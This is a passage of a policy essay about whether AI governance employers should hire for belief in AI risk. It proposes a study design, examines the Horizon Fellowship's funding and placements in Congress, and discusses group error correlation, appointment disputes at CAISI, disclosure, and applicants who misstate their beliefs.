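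The researchers in Zambia could weigh children to see whether health workers had made them healthier, but nobody can count the catastrophes an AI governance adviser has prevented. The number of memos an adviser writes doesn't show whether the work helped.

Some governance work is closer to the health workers' job. An investigator at the EU's AI Office closes cases, and a court may later judge whether she prepared them well. A model evaluator either finds a flaw that another team has planted or misses it. The experiments are a better guide to jobs like these than to advising ministers. Motives also matter least in these jobs, because an employer can check the results.

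### A direct test

Researchers could borrow from both the Zambian and the American experiments to compare convinced and unconvinced people in AI governance. They could keep employers from selecting on conviction, though they could not assign it at random as Carpenter and Gong assigned candidates. Several employers would agree on a set of similar posts and a skill test that assessors mark without knowing who took it. Applicants would answer questions about how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, when they expect transformative AI, and what they would give up to work on it. Separate questions would measure public service motivation. Employers would never see the answers, so applicants would gain nothing by exaggerating. A lottery would then fill the posts from everyone above an agreed score on the test.

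All recruits would take the same course on AI risk, as the Zambian recruits trained together. Otherwise the convinced recruits might do better only because they had read more. Some people would change their minds during the course, so the researchers would have to repeat the questions afterwards.

The recruits would then do two kinds of task. The first would have precise instructions, for example to find the loophole in an old draft law from another field, where later events revealed the answer. For the second, they would get a month and a small budget to work on whatever they thought most important. Graders would score the results without knowing the recruits' views. Half the graders should be worried about AI and half sceptical, and the researchers should report the two groups' scores separately, since each group might favour people who agree with it. After three and five years, the researchers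 would find out who still worked on AI and what they had done without being asked.

Defenders of the requirement should predict that convinced recruits will do better on the open task and stay longer, but do about equally well on the loophole task. Critics should predict that skill test scores will predict performance on both tasks, and that knowing a recruit's views will add almost nothing to the forecast. Because each recruit does both tasks, the researchers can compare results within the same person, which takes fewer people than comparing separate groups.

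They would still need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, a study needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each. The European Commission's 40 posts for 2027 would make two groups of 20, enough to detect only a very large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The 300 or so places a year on fellowships for people outside research could detect about a third of a standard deviation, if they divided evenly. A difference of that size means that the middle person in the better group outperforms about 63% of the other group. No single employer could run such a study alone.

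Even this design would show only whether convinced applicants do better than others with the same skill score, which is what an employer needs to know when hiring. It would not show that conviction causes the difference, since convinced people might also be more curious or have more free time. To test the cause, researchers could randomly offer recruits one of two equally long additional courses, either on the case for worrying about AI or on legislative procedure. If the first group became more worried and then chose better projects, conviction would be a likely reason, although they would also have learned more about the risks.

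A cheaper study could begin with employers that already set work tests, as GovAI does. With applicants' consent, researchers could compare test scores with confidential answers about AI risk to see whether skill and conviction go together. They would have to include rejected applicants. If an employer hires anyone who is either very skilled or very convinced, its less skilled staff will all be convinced, so skill and conviction will seem to trade off among staff even if they are unrelated among applicants. Ashraf and colleagues questioned everyone who came for an interview in Zambia, so they could see that the career poster had attracted people with less concern for others only among the weaker candidates.

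## The effects of selecting staff by belief

Even if convinced staff worked harder and chose better projects, hiring people for their convictions could do harm that would not show up in a comparison of individual workers. Critics say it distorts what politicians pay attention to, fills offices with people who make the same mistakes, and reduces public trust in the field. The best-known dispute concerns the Horizon Fellowship, which pays experts in AI and biotechnology to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

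### A fellowship and its funder

On 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. The three senators leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Bordelon wrote that the fellows had close ties to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks.

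The funder, Open Philanthropy, also had ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the funder or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

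In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) summed up the report by saying that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. The word is only partly fair, because Bordelon found some of his evidence, including the former OpenAI employee's background, on Horizon's own website. Still, a constituent meeting a Senate aide might not guess that a foundation was paying the aide. Some placements also had little to do with the dispute. One senator's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and science funding. Both offices had an interest in playing down the fellows' influence.

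In 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, took up the story in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It reported that two Horizon fellows had worked on export controls, one of them at the bureau that administers the controls. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. This is weak evidence of influence, since a Republican senator could easily want such a bill because of China. Horizon replied that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that the offices they join direct their work. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows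 had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

### Whether Horizon chose fellows for their beliefs

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told Politico the fellowship does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But Bordelon had found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the programme would look at applicants who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By the time Bordelon wrote, this language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

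The two statements in the document are compatible, since someone can take an interest in a risk without expecting it to happen. But anyone who read the document before applying would have learned what the funder cared about and could have written an application to match. The document is good evidence that the funder hoped for people who shared its interests, but poor evidence that it turned anyone away for not sharing them.

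The published criteria for Horizon's 2027 fellowship do not mention catastrophic risk. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), strong candidates generally have expertise in a technology, which they can show through a job, coursework, research or private study, but they don't need policy experience. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon also runs a part-time programme for people moving into AI policy. The criteria in its *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) begin with "passion for public service".

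An organisation can select by belief without asking about it, because where it advertises affects who applies. Effective altruism's opportunities board listed the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks, while university careers offices circulated the call for 2027. Suppose half the applicants come from the board and half from universities, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are convinced of long-term AI risk. Half of all applicants are then convinced. If skill is unrelated to belief, a programme that hires purely on skill can expect half its fellows to be convinced too.

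Zwetsloot went into the field because he became convinced that AI might have a big impact on society, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. The fellows' work had included auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa, and one fellow had helped to run a government programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks. This range of work suggests that Horizon did not choose fellows to promote a single worry about AI.

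Most fellows stay in policy. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge had earlier put the figure at 100% in its favourable review, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, but there had been just over 50 placements and it thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. TechCongress, a similar programme founded by a former Democratic staffer, has placed 140 technologists in Congress, and two thirds of its graduates move into public service and nonprofits, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). By the end of 2025, 35 of them had become congressional staffers, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The two programmes count different jobs, and neither figure shows how many fellows would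 have gone into policy anyway. Still, whoever chooses the fellows also helps to choose who will be advising government years later.

### What gets onto the agenda

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential dangers would draw lawmakers away from the harms of existing AI systems, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought this might happen because Congress had so little attention to spare for technology that it could act once and then move on. If a fellow persuades a senator to use that one chance on licences for the most advanced models, a bill on discriminatory hiring software may have to wait years.

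Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related claim in survey experiments published in 2025. People who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that public worry about one reduces worry about the other. Congress, however, has limited time, and a committee that spends its only free morning in a month on AI and bioweapons cannot also hold a hearing on hiring software that month. To test Venkatasubramanian's claim, researchers would have to compare the bills and hearings of offices before and after a fellow arrived with those of similar offices that had none.

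Later events count against the strongest version of the charge. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later Politico report, described a campaign led by IBM and Meta whose members included Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It quoted Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had earlier said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. He now said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. The Congress of 2023 and 2024 ended without passing the licensing plan that worried Raji. So if the network was trying to put catastrophe at the top of the agenda, it had limited success. Present harms could still have received less attention, because hearings take up as much time when a bill fails as when it passes.

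Raji also feared that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would mainly burden companies with vast resources. Either could be right, depending on who has to comply. A licence that costs $5 million would hardly trouble a company with $20 billion in revenue, but could ruin one with $10 million. Illinois avoided this problem by exempting smaller developers from its law. The companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A senator therefore could not infer a fellow's position on licensing from the fellow's links to the industry.

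### When colleagues make the same mistakes

Raji said the people in Open Philanthropy's network were "so homogenous in their ideology" that they were much better coordinated than their critics. Such uniformity helps in a campaign but is a weakness when a group is trying to find out what is true.

Suppose n people each estimate something uncertain, such as the chance that a new rule will backfire, and their errors are equally large on average. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out when the group averages its estimates. If they all learned from the same sources, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The group's average is then only as accurate as the average of

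n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With r at 0.1, a group of 20 is worth about 6.9 independent opinions, and with r at 0.5 it is worth about 1.9. Hiring more people of the same kind hardly helps, because however large the group becomes, it can never be worth more than 1/r opinions, which is 2 when r is 0.5.

An outsider, such as a sceptic, can therefore be valuable even if she is less accurate. Adding a twenty-first person of the same kind to the group with r at 0.5 adds less than 0.01 of an independent opinion. Adding an outsider whose errors have twice the variance but are unrelated to everyone else's adds half an opinion. The group gets this full benefit only if it gives her estimate about a fifth of the total weight, which is much more than one vote in 21, and it gets no benefit if it ignores her.

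Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argued in 2024 that the AI safety community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge had come to reinforce each other. They examined web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A student might hear about long-term AI risk from a careers adviser, read about it on a forum, enter an essay competition and then cite the community's forecasts in her first job. She would come across the same few arguments at each stage and might mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

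The members also have similar backgrounds. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which about 70% leaned left, 69% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. People with similar backgrounds can still disagree about AI, so we can't infer r from these figures.

The value of r probably depends on the question. Muehlhauser's experienced longtermists could not agree on which goals would help, so their errors about policy may be only weakly correlated. They agreed much more on whether advanced AI is dangerous, and selecting staff by belief makes them most alike on that question. If they were wrong about the danger, few of their colleagues would be likely to notice. Other groups have the same problem. Twenty lawyers from the same civil rights organisation may share blind spots about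 what an AI model can do, and twenty former employees of one company may all trust its safety tests too much.

Shared errors can be an advantage when any one person can act alone. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of twenty people would take a harmful step was about 97% when their errors were independent. If their errors were identical, all twenty would make the same choice, and the chance would fall to about 16%. A uniform group may be less likely to have a member act rashly alone, though its votes and consensus deserve less trust.

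### Appointments and accusations of capture

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center and was one of the best-known researchers in AI safety. The sources said staff feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. The government appointed him the following month. VentureBeat's report shows that a reputation for holding such beliefs can worry colleagues, but it does not show how many staff shared the worry or whether his work justified it.

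The institute, now called CAISI, had another dispute over an appointment in 2026. The Trump administration pushed out its director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked there. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. None of these accounts mentions Burns's views on long-term risk, so he seems to have lost the job because of a former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after three months, and the administration did not say why. In November the agency still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing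 its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

By then senior officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Forlini reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, and that a Pentagon under-secretary called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public about AI, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought it posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But the attacks give a young official reason to worry that her associations will harm her career.

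The accusations contradict one another. In 2023, critics said that people worried about catastrophe were serving the interests of the big AI companies. In 2026, officials said that such people were holding American AI back. An organisation cannot satisfy both groups by changing whom it hires. It can try to keep the trust of both political parties, as GovAI does by promising its fellows "good-faith engagement across political lines". Horizon has had some success with this. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists people who attended the 2025 workshop and now work at or with the White House science office, CAISI and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Ties to effective altruism have evidently not ruled out all work with Republicans, though the list doesn't show who was turned away.

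### Who else would advise Congress

Defenders of these programmes point out that every issue group hires believers, and that nobody objects when an environmental charity employs people who care about forests. The comparison works well for an advocacy group that lobbies under its own name, but less well for a fellow who drafts bills in a senator's office on someone else's payroll. That arrangement is old, though. TechCongress modelled itself on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation health fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. If Stretton's rule applied to every funder with views on policy, a health foundation could not pay for health experts either. The objection is stronger when the funder also has a financial stake, as Moskovitz did in Anthropic.

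They also say that Congress needs the help. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...*, found that no member of the House appeared to have a personal staffer who worked only on AI, though one Republican was about to hire the first. Meanwhile, companies fill the gap with briefings. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million combined, according to Transformer’s *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Not all of that went on AI, but a senator who turned away every foundation-funded fellow would probably rely more on companies, which have a much larger financial interest in AI policy.

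This argument strongly supports using outside help until Congress has its own experts, but only weakly supports relying on it permanently. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Congress once did so through the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports over 23 years, all approved by a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. The office cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in the 1990s, and one expert thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. The office's staff presumably had opinions too, but members of both parties could check their work before publication. Zwetsloot has said that he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary.

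David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Disclosure may address the concern about trust better than neutrality does, because outsiders can check it. Nobody can prove that a fellow has no opinions, but a senator who knows who funds the fellow can ask a second expert about the clauses that matter most to that funder. In 2023, a RAND researcher sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staffers and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because it was not final. Publishing the draft with his name and a list of RAND's funders would have let critics like Raji respond before the staffers had made up their minds.

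Horizon's funding is only partly public in this sense. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. Another $14 million, nearly half the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors not named in public filings. Horizon could ask those donors for permission to publish their names. Disclosure would do less about the other problems with selecting staff by belief, since 20 like-minded advisers would still tend to make the same errors.

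### People who only profess the belief

A test of belief also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose 100 people apply to an employer who wants them to be worried about long-term AI risk, and 20 of them are. If a quarter of the other 80 pretend, 40 people pass and only half of them are convinced. If the test becomes well known and half of the 80 pretend, 60 pass and only a third are convinced. In both cases, every unconvinced person who passes was willing to deceive the employer, and the employer has lost the honest sceptics, who are the people most likely to tell a manager that a plan is wrong.

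Employers can look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a sacrifice. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon had to choose people who would work for public-sector salaries in the long run, and did not want to pay so much that it attracted others. Most fellows then had a base salary of $105,000, and the figure for 2027 is $130,000. A low salary deters people who mainly want money, but people with savings or rich parents can accept it more easily. Accepting it is also clearer evidence of a willingness to serve the public than of any belief about AI.

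Another option is to ask every applicant for the best argument that AI could cause a catastrophe and the best argument that it will not. A sceptic can answer honestly, and someone who has only memorised the approved conclusion will struggle to argue the other side. The question tests understanding, which may be most of what an employer needs for jobs with clear instructions, but it cannot show who would still care about the problem in ten years.

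Federal job applicants may now have a reason to hide concern about AI risk instead of feigning it. Someone who is convinced that AI could kill millions of people, and has seen what the Department of War posted, might leave a fellowship off her CV and say she is interested in American competitiveness. Her employer would then be unaware of her views and unable to allow for them when she recommends a rule.
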